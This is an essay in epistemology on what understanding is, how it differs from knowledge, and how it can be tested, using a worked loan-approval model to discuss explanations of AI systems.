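# Philosophical accounts of understanding and the tests built on them

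## What understanding is and what a test of it must measure

Understanding, in the sense that interests philosophers of knowledge and of science, is the state of a person who sees why something is so, or how the parts of a subject hang together. Scientists name it as a goal of research and teachers as a goal of schooling. Most people rank it above the mere possession of facts. A student can memorize a stack of facts from a textbook and understand very little, whereas it is hard to picture someone who understands a great deal and knows almost nothing. (The contrast comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*.)

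Understanding is an old topic in philosophy that was long neglected. Translators used to render the Greek *episteme* as "knowledge", but a number of scholars now prefer "understanding", because Plato and Aristotle reserved the word for people who had a systematic view of a subject or grasped its causes. Modern theorists of knowledge mostly studied single beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, and returned to understanding only at the end of the twentieth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes. Philosophers of science had also avoided the topic, because many of them suspected that understanding was only a feeling.

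### Understanding a decision and understanding a model

Suppose a lender uses a small model that approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least 20 (all amounts in thousands) and they have held their job for at least two years. One applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 18 and five years in the job. Since 50 − 36 = 14, the model rejects the application. The lender tells the applicant that the loan was "refused because the debt was too high; at 15 it would have been approved". This explanation is true, because with a debt of 15 the result would have been 50 − 30 = 20, which just meets the threshold.

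A person might want to understand why the model refused this applicant, which philosophers call understanding-why, or explanatory understanding. They might also want to understand the model itself. Understanding a whole subject or system, such as thermodynamics or a credit model, is called objectual understanding. The two also differ in grammar, since "understands why" takes a clause and plain "understands" takes a noun. The word has other uses too. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, lists understanding German and understanding how to play the trumpet. It can also refer to a skill that depends little on explanations, like that of the ballplayer in Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, who understands how to catch a fly ball but cannot explain how he does it.

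Philosophers disagree about which of the two kinds is central. Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig say it is understanding a subject, while Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills say it is understanding-why. Khalifa argues that explanatory understanding captures everything philosophically important in objectual understanding. In the lender example, his view would presumably mean that understanding the model requires only having correct explanations of its decisions and seeing how those explanations relate to one another. Even if he is right, someone writing a test still has to choose which kind to measure, because a question about this one refusal and a question about the next forty applicants require very different amounts of understanding.

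Understanding also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Khalifa uses his car as an example. He knows that pressing the pedal makes it move, which is enough to count as understanding why it moves when the topic is driving around Vermont, but far from enough in a repair shop. Likewise, an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off before reapplying needs to understand less about the lender's model than an auditor who has to decide whether the lender should be using it at all. We therefore can't say definitely whether a reader understood until someone specifies what the reader was supposed to be able to do.

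### Three questions for any account

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account of understanding has to specify what the person understands, what state of mind the person is in, and what makes that state a success. In the traditional analysis of knowledge, the object is a true proposition, the state of mind is belief, and the belief succeeds as knowledge when the person has a proper justification for it. These three parts have proved harder to specify for understanding.

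Most writers agree that to understand something is to grasp some kind of connection, but they disagree about where the connection lies. Carl Hempel, the most influential theorist of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, located it among statements. On his view, a person understands why a metal bar rusted by seeing that a sentence about the rust follows from a general law together with sentences about the damp air and what the bar is made of. Others hold that the connection is in the world, and that the person grasps how the rust depends on the damp.

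John Greco distinguishes the object a person understands from the vehicle through which the person understands it, a distinction that matters for testing. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is its object. The lender's explanation is also a vehicle. Its object is how the decision depended on the applicant's debt, and a reader can follow every word of the explanation without understanding that dependence.

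Some philosophers think understanding requires more than belief. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. On this view, such abilities are part of understanding itself. Khalifa agrees that understanding requires these abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because ordinary scientific knowledge requires them too.

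Understanding depends first on accuracy. A man who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why his house burned down, however coherent his explanation is. It is less clear whether someone with a correct explanation must also have reached it through good evidence rather than luck. This question is part of the dispute over whether understanding is just a kind of knowledge.

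### The feeling of understanding

In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) describe explanation as a relation between a theory and a phenomenon, and understanding as a relation between a theory, a phenomenon and a person. An explanation can be good or bad whether or not anybody reads it, but understanding depends on the reader, so the same explanation may produce understanding in one reader and none in another. Hempel and his followers saw this dependence on a person as a reason to leave understanding out of the philosophy of science.

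His worry builds on *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), in which Hempel and Oppenheim separated a feeling of familiarity from what they called theoretical understanding, which consists in showing that the thing to be explained is a special case of a general regularity. For instance, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column first drops and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens before the mercury starts to expand. Given the laws of expansion, we should expect the initial drop.

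They argued that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. Free fall is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains it. Conversely, biologists who explained life by a "vital force" offered a familiar-sounding metaphor with no laws behind it, so nobody could test it. Their best example, which they credit to Edgar Zilsel, is a town under long bombardment. People find it as easy to understand that morale in such a town should collapse as that the town should turn defiant. Since they would have this feeling of understanding with either outcome, it isn't evidence about which one occurred, or why.

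Hempel later wrote that an answer may resolve the questioner's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, which requires claims that people can check by observation. A conspiracy theory, for example, can resolve someone's perplexity without making such claims.

Critics accepted the point about the feeling but rejected the conclusion. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since it involves belief, yet few people think this makes knowledge merely subjective. Michael Scriven had already observed in 1962 that understanding can be tested as objectively as knowledge, and that schools test for it in examinations. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, a view most philosophers now share. His claim is about whether a person has understood, while Hempel and Oppenheim had used similar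 wording about what makes an explanation sound.

The feeling of understanding is not sufficient for understanding, since conspiracy theorists have the feeling without understanding. Nor does it seem necessary, given a case of Finnur Dellsén's that Hannon discusses. Alice has failed every school assignment this year. When she meets geometry for the first time, she turns out to have a gift for it and derives the Pythagorean theorem unaided, but to her the proof looks no different from her earlier failures. Dellsén used the case to make a point about justification, which Hannon doubts it proves, but it seems to work as an example of understanding without the feeling.

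J. D. Trout sharply criticized reliance on the feeling of understanding, and de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, took him to be dismissing understanding altogether as irrelevant or even dangerous. Trout (2005), in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, replied that de Regt had misread him, because he had distinguished genuine understanding from the counterfeit kind. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* notes that, despite this dispute, both men identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

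The feeling of understanding does have defenders, and de Regt and colleagues report two in their own volume. Peter Lipton thought the "aha" experience might guide scientists towards better explanations as well as reward them for finding one. Stephen Grimm holds that the feeling is conditionally reliable, because an idea feels right when it fits a person's other beliefs, and so the feeling is about as trustworthy as those beliefs. This is plausible, and it means that the feeling can mislead people whose other beliefs are false. For example, a loan applicant who wrongly assumes that lenders set a fixed ceiling on debt will find the lender's explanation satisfying because it fits that assumption.

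Asking people whether they understood therefore collects reports of the feeling of understanding rather than testing understanding itself. Even if Grimm is right, an investigator could rely only on reports from people with accurate background beliefs, and would need another test to identify them. In ordinary speech, people already trust test results over the feeling, as when a student says, "I thought I understood this subject, but my recent grade suggests I don't." The same caution applies to the ratings that researchers collect from users of AI systems and to people's confidence that they know how a bicycle works.

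### From a concept to a score

If the feeling of understanding is not an adequate measure, an investigator has to operationalize understanding, which means turning the concept into a procedure that produces an observable result or a score. Nobody can see another person's understanding directly, but the same is true of other things that can be tested for. Hempel and Oppenheim compared motives to the electric charge on a metal sphere. Neither can be observed directly, but indirect tests can establish that it is present, provided the procedure is reasonably clear and precise.

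A test with a clear procedure may still measure the wrong thing. A test's validity is the degree to which its scores reflect what it is meant to measure. A reader who doesn't understand a text can score well by repeating its words or by finding a simpler rule that happens to give the right answers. An arithmetic mistake or trouble expressing an answer can also lead to a low score for someone who understands.

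In an early example from physics, Lord Kelvin's test of whether we understand a subject was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" The test is definite, but mechanical models of the atom failed with the arrival of quantum theory. Werner Heisenberg believed that a theory nobody could visualize might still provide understanding, in which case Kelvin's test would fail people who had understood. Erwin Schrödinger thought that we cannot understand what we cannot comprehend in space and time, so he would have had more sympathy for a test like Kelvin's. The two physicists could have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether the scores measured understanding, because judging a test's validity requires some prior view of what understanding is.

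Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use three main tests of understanding. In a simulatability test, a person predicts the AI model's output. In a transfer test, a person applies the explanation to a problem it did not cover. In an explain-back test, a person restates the explanation in their own words and someone grades the result.

### What the applicant now knows

The reader of the lender's explanation has learned that the model refused the loan, that the size of the debt made the difference, and that a debt of 15 would have changed the outcome. All of this is true, and it is useful to an applicant who can pay off 3 and apply again with nothing else changed.

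However, the explanation omits much of what the decision depended on. It doesn't mention income, although an income of 56 with the same debt of 18 would also have brought approval (56 − 36 = 20). "Refused because the income was too low" would have been equally correct. Khalifa holds that, other things equal, a person understands a fact better the more completely she grasps its correct explanations and the relations between them. By that measure, a reader who sees that the debt was too high *for this income* understands the refusal better than one who sees only that the debt was too high. The explanation also omits time in the job, which made no difference to this refusal but could decide the next one.

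The lender's explanation also leaves out the general rule. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out the same gap in the everyday explanation that a car turned over because a tyre burst. Without a law and the relevant conditions, nobody could have predicted the accident from it. A reader who wants to predict the model's decisions has to supply a rule herself, and the easiest is that the model rejects any applicant with debt above 15. Here is how that guess performs on five new applicants.

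| Income | Debt | Years in job | Reader's guess | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 5 | refuse | refuse (50 − 34 = 16) |
| 50 | 12 | 5 | approve | approve (50 − 24 = 26) |
| 80 | 25 | 5 | refuse | approve (80 − 50 = 30) |
| 40 | 15 | 5 | approve | refuse (40 − 30 = 10) |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | approve | refuse (under two years) |

This reader would get full marks on a test made up of the first two applicants and zero on a test made up of the other three, though her beliefs about the model are the same in both cases. Reading more carefully would not have raised the low score, because the sentence she received left out parts of the rule.

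She seems to have some idea why the model refused the loan, since she can name a true cause and a change that would have reversed the decision. Some philosophers would say this gives her a modest degree of understanding. Others would say she knows why the model refused the loan but does not yet understand the decision.

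## How understanding differs from knowledge

If the loan applicant has good reason to trust the lender, she presumably knows that her debt caused the refusal. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, understanding why something is so is just knowing its cause, so she also understands why she was refused. Likewise, someone chopping onions understands why her eyes are watering as soon as she knows that the onions are the cause. Hannon calls this view reductionism. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) noted that philosophers of science mostly took it for granted, while nearly every theorist of knowledge who had written seriously about understanding rejected it.

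If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it must require belief, truth and justification, and it can't be mere luck. Opponents of reductionism about understanding therefore look for cases in which someone understands something without meeting one of these conditions.

Ordinary language offers some evidence both for and against a distinction between understanding and knowledge. Alison Hills reports that French, German, Russian and Hebrew all have separate verbs for the two. But "I understand why it happened, but I don't know why it happened" sounds wrong, and even Hills agrees, though she thinks such a sentence can be true.

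Linda Zagzebski distinguished understanding from knowledge in a different way. A person may know something without knowing that she knows it, but Zagzebski thought that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do, since the connection they grasp is open to their own mind. Grimm replies with the example of a man who finds his refrigerator dark, warm and unplugged, and so takes himself to understand why it stopped. In fact, a short circuit broke it, and somebody then pulled the plug for fear of fire. Nothing in the owner's mind reveals his mistake. Grimm allows that Zagzebski may be right about our understanding of concepts, but her claim looks false for anything whose causes lie outside the mind, such as a lender's decision.

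### Understanding by luck

A woman glances at a clock that reads two, and it is two, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. Jonathan Kvanvig argued forty years later that luck of this sort can destroy knowledge and leave understanding intact. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018), set out his argument in steps:

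1. To know a body of information, a person must know a number of the truths that make it up.
2. To know a truth, a person must have a connection to it that is not accidental.
3. To understand a body of information, a person needs no such connection.
4. So understanding a body of information does not require knowing it, and is not a kind of knowledge.

The dispute has mostly been about the third step. Kvanvig agreed that the beliefs must be true, but he thought they become understanding through how the person fits them together in her head, regardless of how she acquired them. In his example, someone reads an accurate book about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, and can now answer any question about it. Most other books on the subject were full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer the one she picked up. Kvanvig says that she understands the Comanche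 dominance but doesn't know the truths she read, because she could so easily have read falsehoods. In a later version, the book is false throughout, and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every false sentence into a true one. Kvanvig's view implies that even this reader can understand the Comanche dominance.

Many philosophers find the second version hard to accept. Duncan Pritchard responded by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring, and someone who wants to deceive the owner makes up a story about faulty wiring that happens to be correct. Pritchard calls this Gettier luck, which he thinks rules out both knowledge and understanding. Now suppose the owner asks a reliable source, but every other source he might have asked would have given him a plausible but mistaken account. This is environmental luck. The standard example, which *Environmental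 Luck and the Structure of Understanding* credits to Carl Ginet, is a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Pritchard holds that environmental luck rules out knowledge but not understanding, so he keeps Kvanvig's conclusion but gives up the example of the misread book.

Grimm argues that luck undermines understanding just as it undermines knowledge. In one of his cases, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping a table and a vase falling off it, and by coincidence this is happening in front of him. His beliefs are true and fit together properly, but he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat, so Grimm concludes that he doesn't understand why the vase fell. In another case, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut on an anvil, and the chestnut shatters. Normally the anvil is so hot that the chestnuts burst by themselves,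 and the blacksmith times his hammer to graze them as they do. This time the anvil is cold and the hammer shatters the chestnut. Becky correctly credits the hammer, but on any other visit she would have given the same explanation and been wrong. Grimm thinks she no more understands why the chestnut shattered than a driver who happens to look at the one real barn among fakes knows that it is a barn.

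Grimm then returns to the Comanche book and asks whether its author was a reliable source. Suppose the author reached a correct explanation through extremely shoddy research, generalizing from a single example. The author surely doesn't understand why the Comanche prevailed, and it is hard to see how readers could get from him an understanding he lacks. If the author is a real expert and only the surrounding books are bad, Grimm is willing to say that the reader understands, but also that she knows. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each take a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one book is correct. Asked which child knows the capital, people pick the one whose book said Vienna. If we add that this child had already believed twenty books of falsehoods, we become reluctant to say that she knows, and in a parallel case about the Comanche we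 become equally reluctant to say that the reader understands.

| Where the luck lies | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad source happens to be right | understanding only | neither | neither |
| A good source among many bad ones | understanding only | understanding only | both or neither, depending on the details |

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, also denies that a person can understand something by luck. He argues that understanding requires the ability to evaluate explanations reliably, and that the existing examples do not show that it is compatible with luck.

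Grimm seems to be right about bad sources. His treatment of good sources in bad surroundings is less secure, because it depends on the claim that Hawthorne's child has knowledge. A philosopher with a stricter standard for knowledge could accept all of Grimm's verdicts about understanding and still agree with Pritchard that a person can understand something without knowing it.

### What people say about lucky cases

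Both sides appeal to what seems natural to say, so psychologists and philosophers have asked people outside the debate. Wilkenfeld and his co-authors gave 154 adults one of four versions of the chestnut story. In the first, Becky is simply right about the hammer. In the second, she is right only because the blacksmith mistimed his trick, and in the third, only because a hallucination happened to match reality. In the fourth, she is wrong. In half the conditions, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Becky "knows why the chestnut exploded", and in the other half, whether she "understands why".

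The mistimed trick made no significant difference to how readily people credited Becky with knowledge and understanding, compared with the version that involved no luck. The hallucination brought both ratings down to around the middle of the scale, and the false belief brought them close to the bottom. The ratings for knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly in any of the four versions. To see whether people might separate the two if they saw both questions together, the researchers put both to another 46 adults and again found no difference. They also found no difference with "Swampman", a being with true beliefs about science whom a lightning strike assembles by chance out of swamp matter. Kvanvig had thought that such a being would understand without knowing.

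The first experiment excluded 132 further participants for wrong answers to comprehension questions, although Wilkenfeld and colleagues report that including them would not have changed the pattern. As Grimm predicted, judgements of knowledge and understanding moved together. But he also thought that Becky lacked both when the blacksmith mistimed his trick, and most participants said she had both. Ordinary judgements therefore support the third step of Kvanvig's argument, at least for environmental luck, but count against the second.

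In *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) tested whether philosophers would answer differently. They recruited some participants through philosophy blogs and others through an online marketplace, and analysed 448 responses to eight stories, four of which concerned understanding-why. In one, a chemist named Kate happens to pick up the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with, and it correctly indicates that oxygen caused a reaction. In the matching control story, all the instruments work. Participants rated Kate's understanding almost the same in both stories (5.66 with luck and 5.57 without, on a seven-point scale). They rated her knowledge lower with luck (5.28) than without (5.68), but the difference was not significant.

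The researchers, two of whom had argued against reductionism, found more encouraging results among people with a graduate degree in philosophy. Across the two understanding-why scenarios, this group rated knowledge at 4.73 with luck and 5.49 without, while its ratings of understanding were nearly the same (5.35 and 5.24). People with less training rated knowledge at 5.67 and 5.88. This looks like the pattern Pritchard predicts, but the difference in how luck affected trained and untrained people was not statistically significant for these stories. The 24 people who called themselves highly expert in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, did not fit the pattern, because they rated both understanding and knowledge lower in the lucky cases. These numbers are small and don't justify much confidence in either direction.

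If understanding is partly a skill, it also matters whether luck undermines knowing how to do something. In Carter and colleagues' study, luck oddly raised people's ratings of know-how, but *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports experiments in which luck seems to undermine it.

In a companion paper, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo found that people are more reluctant to say "understands" than "knows" when the person described has very little explanatory information. This reluctance went together with an unwillingness to defer to that person as an expert. In everyday use, then, the difference between "understands" and "knows" seems to depend more on how much of the explanation a person has than on how she came by it.

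### Understanding without belief, or against the evidence

Hills also argues from a case in which a person ignores evidence. A student reads that Napoleon was well organized, tactically astute and ruthless, and concludes that he was a great military leader. She can explain why, and can do the same for Wellington. Then her history teacher, whom she trusts completely, tells her that Napoleon was not a great leader. The teacher says this only because he dislikes Napoleon, but the student doesn't know that, and she ignores his testimony without good reason. Hills says that the student still understands why Napoleon was a great leader, although the testimony has removed the justification that knowledge requires. Hannon suggests instead that the student only thinks she understands, since real understanding may not survive the dismissal of a source she regards as extremely trustworthy.

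In other cases, the person lacks the relevant belief. In one that Daniel Wilkenfeld devised, an investigator called Richard works out that failed O-rings destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. False evidence from a cover-up then lowers his confidence to about 30 per cent, though he still has a detailed and correct model of how the failure would have caused the explosion. Wilkenfeld says that Richard understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon objects that if we asked Richard why it exploded, he would say that he didn't know or would give a wrong answer. Hannon seems right about the explosion, but Richard clearly understands how O-ring failure would destroy a shuttle. Similarly, a creationist can understand the theory of evolution without believing any of it. Such people understand an explanation or a theory, and they do have true beliefs about what it implies.

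### Understanding and being told

If a station announcer says that the next train arrives at 4:15, the passengers now know when it arrives. Myles Burnyeat observed in 1980 that understanding doesn't normally pass from one person to another this way. A teacher who understands how type 2 diabetes works can tell her students everything she knows about it, and some of them may still not understand it. If telling people something can give them knowledge but not understanding, the two seem to be different.

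According to Zagzebski, telling someone something may not give them understanding, because each person has to see a connection for herself. Hills thinks understanding involves an ability to draw inferences and give explanations, and nobody acquires an ability just by being told something. She uses this to explain why we find it odd when someone relies entirely on another person's word about a moral question. For example, I might accept your word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how owing them help makes it right to give.

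Kenneth Boyd and Grimm think that one person can pass understanding to another by telling, if the hearer is ready for it. In a later example of Grimm's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person arrives late for a meeting and explains with the single word "traffic". The others understand at once because they already know how traffic delays people. Boyd adds that the need to see things for oneself does little to show that understanding can't be passed on, because people must also do their own believing and can still learn the time of a train from someone else.

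In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) challenges the idea that understanding is always the achievement of the person who has it. On that view, someone who understands deserves sole credit for it, as Roger Federer does for a winning shot, even though his coaches helped him become the player he is. Second-hand knowledge can be mostly someone else's achievement. Malfatti imagines sitting behind a pillar at a performance of *Othello* when the woman in the next seat whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. The listener now knows this, but nearly all the credit belongs to the neighbour, who could see the stage. Malfatti argues that we depend on other people for understanding in the same ways as we do for knowledge, so the credit for understanding can be shared too.

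The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The word "traffic" supplies the only piece its hearers are missing, whereas the diabetes students lack much more. Even simple factual knowledge needs some preparation, since the announcement about the train is useless to someone who has never heard of trains. Understanding presumably needs much more, but that is a difference of degree, and Burnyeat's observation doesn't by itself show that understanding isn't knowledge.

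The same examples do show that a person can know what caused something without understanding why it happened. Grimm describes getting into his car and finding all the gauges dead. A mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. Grimm now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but no idea how a switch could do that. Pritchard imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. According to Pritchard, the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire.

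Reductionists hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so they can accept that both cases involve knowledge without understanding. They can say that the boy lacks some further knowledge, such as how a fault in a wire produces heat. Grimm sees a difficulty, because a student can accept every line of a proof on her teacher's word and still not see why the theorem is true. Accepting more statements will not necessarily help her. He answers that some beliefs involve more than acceptance. A child who sees that 2 + 2 must equal 4 is in a different state of mind from one who believes it because an adult said so, yet we still call the first child's state knowledge. Understanding could be knowledge of this richer kind, if someone can say what the "seeing" or grasping consists of.

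### Understanding from models that are false

Philosophers call knowledge factive, meaning that it requires truth. For example, nobody can know that the Titanic sank in 1911, because it sank in 1912. If people can understand something by means of false claims, and those claims are part of their understanding, then understanding isn't factive and cannot be a kind of knowledge.

Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt argue that scientists routinely gain understanding from claims that aren't true. Physicists explain the behaviour of real gases with the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and don't attract one another, although no such gas exists. Elgin calls such useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". She also points to theories whose central claims were false. Copernicus thought that the earth travels round the sun in a circle, when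 its path is an ellipse, but he understood the motion of the planets far better than the followers of Ptolemy. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes is wrong, strictly speaking, since humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but she understands more about human origins than a child who thinks the two are unrelated.

Kvanvig tried to accommodate such cases by allowing understanding to include false peripheral beliefs, as long as the central ones are true. Elgin's examples seem to undermine this compromise, because a planet's orbit is central to a theory of planetary motion.

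Defenders of truth reply that only the true part of a model provides understanding. On this view, Copernicus's understanding consisted in his correct belief that the planets go round the sun. Hannon similarly distinguishes the route to understanding from what is understood. A false model of gases can be an excellent route, but the scientist who uses it ends up understanding how real gases behave, and her beliefs about that are true or nearly so. She doesn't come to believe the model's assumption that molecules take up no space. Hannon suggests that if our minds were less limited, we could do without the falsehoods and would understand more.

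This reply works well when a person can separate the false parts of a model from the true ones, but less well when she cannot. Hannon himself grants that defenders of truth may treat felicitous falsehoods as "constitutive of" the understanding that science delivers, and it is hard to see how a falsehood can be both part of understanding and merely a means to it. The seven-year-old is also a problem for the reply because, unlike the physicist, she believes the false claim. If we say that her understanding consists only in the true belief that humans and apes are related, we are describing her thoughts more carefully than she could.

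### Simplified explanations of AI models

The same question arises about explanations of AI systems, many of which are too complicated for anyone to follow in full. A common solution is to build a simpler model that imitates the original system. An influential method called LIME, for example, fits a linear equation to the behaviour of a complex model in a limited range of cases. Researchers then use the equation to identify which features mattered most to a particular decision.

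Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalization objection to explaining an AI system with a simpler model. The simpler model computes its answers in a completely different way from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Critics conclude that it offers only a rationalization, like the respectable reason a person invents for something he did on impulse. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet philosophers widely agree that they can produce a high degree of understanding. If the simpler model is an idealization of the same sort, its differences from the original don't prevent people from using it to understand the original.

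The lender's model is simple enough to state in full, but suppose the lender simplifies it further and tells applicants that the model approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20. This rule is false because it leaves out the requirement of two years in the job. However, it gives the right answer for every applicant who meets that requirement, and it covers much more than the explanation our applicant received. She could work out from it that an income of 56 would have been enough. Someone who has learned this false rule understands the model better than someone who has learned only the true sentence about debt.

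Fleisher appears to be right that an explanation needn't match the original perfectly, but the comparison with physics has a limit. A physicist can use the ideal gas law without acquiring false beliefs because she knows that it is an idealization and roughly when it fails. An applicant who reads the lender's rule doesn't know this about the rule. She will probably believe that time in the job doesn't matter, and if she changes jobs just before she reapplies, she could be refused the loan because of that mistake. The defence of idealizations therefore applies much better to a simplified explanation when the lender also says when it fails, for instance by adding "if you have been in your job for at least two years".

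Understanding a model also differs from understanding what the model is about. Emily Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" for cases in which we don't know how the parts of a model correspond to features of the world. A person could know the lender's rule exactly and have no idea why it counts debt twice, or whether people who fail the rule are more likely to default. Fleisher adds that for complex systems, even a complete account of these links might not help us much, because the features a system tracks may look inscrutable.

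### Khalifa's account: understanding as knowledge of explanations

Khalifa has developed the most detailed recent defence of the view that understanding consists in knowing explanations. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, he starts by asking when one person understands something better than another. On his account, a person can understand it better by grasping more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, or by having a grasp of an explanation that is closer to scientific knowledge.

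According to Khalifa, scientists gain scientific knowledge of an explanation by comparing it with plausible alternatives, testing them all against the evidence and believing whichever survives. An auditor could do this with the lender's model. She notices that the model refused an applicant with a debt of 18, and might suspect that it refuses everyone with a debt above 15. She submits a trial application with an income of 80 and a debt of 25, and the model approves it, so she drops that explanation and looks for a rule that also involves income. She may end up with the same belief as an applicant who read in a letter that the debt was too high for the income. On Khalifa's account, she still understands the refusal better than the applicant does, because she has ruled out other explanations that fitted the first case equally well.

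At the lower end of the scale, he requires only that a person believe an explanation that is at least roughly correct. The least demanding sort of understanding can therefore fall short of knowledge, but understanding approaches knowledge as it improves. He can also treat the disputes about luck, testimony and truth as disputes about degree. The reader of the lucky Comanche book would have some understanding, but less than a historian who had checked the evidence. Wilkenfeld and colleagues read him as holding that this kind of luck at least harms understanding. The son in Pritchard's example would understand a little about why the house burned down, and his father, who can connect the wiring to the fire, would understand more.

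Pritchard would object that the boy doesn't understand at all. It is hard to say who is right, because "he doesn't understand" can also mean "he doesn't understand well enough", just as "he isn't tall" means that he isn't tall enough to count as tall. Khalifa's account is attractive to anyone who wants to measure understanding, because it replaces a single dividing line with a scale. But it leaves open whether everything we value in a person who understands, such as the ability to apply an explanation to a new problem, comes from knowing more explanations and knowing them better.

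### Consequences for tests

If the lender's website picked a reason for each refusal at random, it might happen to pick the debt for our applicant. She would then believe the same things about the refusal as someone who used a reliable website, so she would give the same answers however many questions a tester asked. Asking more questions does help against lucky guesses, since a person who guesses has one chance in two of getting a single approve-or-refuse question right but only one in 32 of getting five right. But it can't detect luck in where a belief came from. Testers who agree with Kvanvig can ignore that kind of luck, while those who agree with Grimm have to find out separately how the person came to her beliefs.

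A loan applicant who has read why the model refused her will tell a tester that her debt was too high. She may be in the same position as the driver who can report that his ignition switch is bad. Her answer is good evidence that she knows the cause, but if understanding is more than that, the tester needs a question she can't answer by repeating what she read.

The dispute about truth affects how a tester should mark answers. Suppose a reader who has been given the simplified rule must predict the outcome for an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job. She calculates 50 − 24 = 26 and predicts approval, but the model refuses the application because one year is too short. Her answer is right if marked against the explanation and wrong if marked against the model. The tester also has to make clear whether he wants the explanation's prediction or her own, since a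 reader who distrusts the lender might grasp the explanation perfectly and still expect the model to do something else. Marking against the explanation shows how well she took in what she was told. To find out whether she can anticipate what the model will do, the tester has to mark against the model, but then a wrong answer doesn't show whether she or the explanation was at fault.

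## Understanding as grasping what depends on what

When a mechanic told Grimm that his ignition switch was bad, Grimm learned why his gauges were dead but still had no idea how a switch could cause that. On a popular view, he had not grasped how the gauges depend on the switch. In a dependence relation, one thing is as it is because of another. Grasping is the mental achievement supposed to separate understanding such a relation from merely accepting a true statement about it.

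Causation is the main kind of dependence, but Jaegwon Kim argued there are others. The properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, and Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates's death, although his death didn't physically act on her. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm borrows another example from David-Hillel Ruben. St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but it would be odd to say that his benevolence caused his goodness. Grimm is content to call all these relations "causes" in a broad sense, and thinks the choice of word makes no philosophical difference.

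The loan model also contains more than one kind of dependence. The applicant's margin of 14 follows by arithmetic from an income of 50 and a debt of 18, but it leads to a refusal because somebody programmed the lender's computer to refuse applicants with that margin.

### Relations in the world and relations among beliefs

Kim contrasted this view with one he found in Hempel, which he called explanatory internalism. On Hempel's account of the rusty bar, a person explains the rust by rearranging things she already accepts, and "all action takes place within the epistemic system". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts Kvanvig as an internalist, because he takes understanding to involve connections between pieces of information and compares those connections to coherence, the way a person's beliefs support one another. An explanatory externalist holds that we grasp relations that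 exist whether or not anybody has beliefs about them.

Coherence isn't enough for understanding. Grimm imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who sees a woman's knee jostle her table and her coffee spill. The shaman believes that he willed the spill, and since people have always humoured him about his powers, this fits everything else he believes. He can even say that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he hadn't willed it to spill. The case isn't a problem for Kvanvig, who also requires the beliefs to be true.

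A more serious problem comes from an old example that philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole 10 metres tall stands on level ground with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which gives 10 ÷ 1 = 10 metres. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both derivations are valid, and both use true premises and the same law. But although we can infer either length from the other, the shadow's length depends on the pole's height and not the other way round. If someone saws 2 metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres, but if someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its end, the pole stays the same height.

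Kvanvig could reply that only explanatory connections count, and that the inference from shadow to pole isn't explanatory. That seems right, but he then has to say why the inference from pole to shadow is explanatory when the reverse isn't. The obvious answer is that the shadow depends on the pole, which is a fact about poles and shadows rather than about anyone's beliefs.

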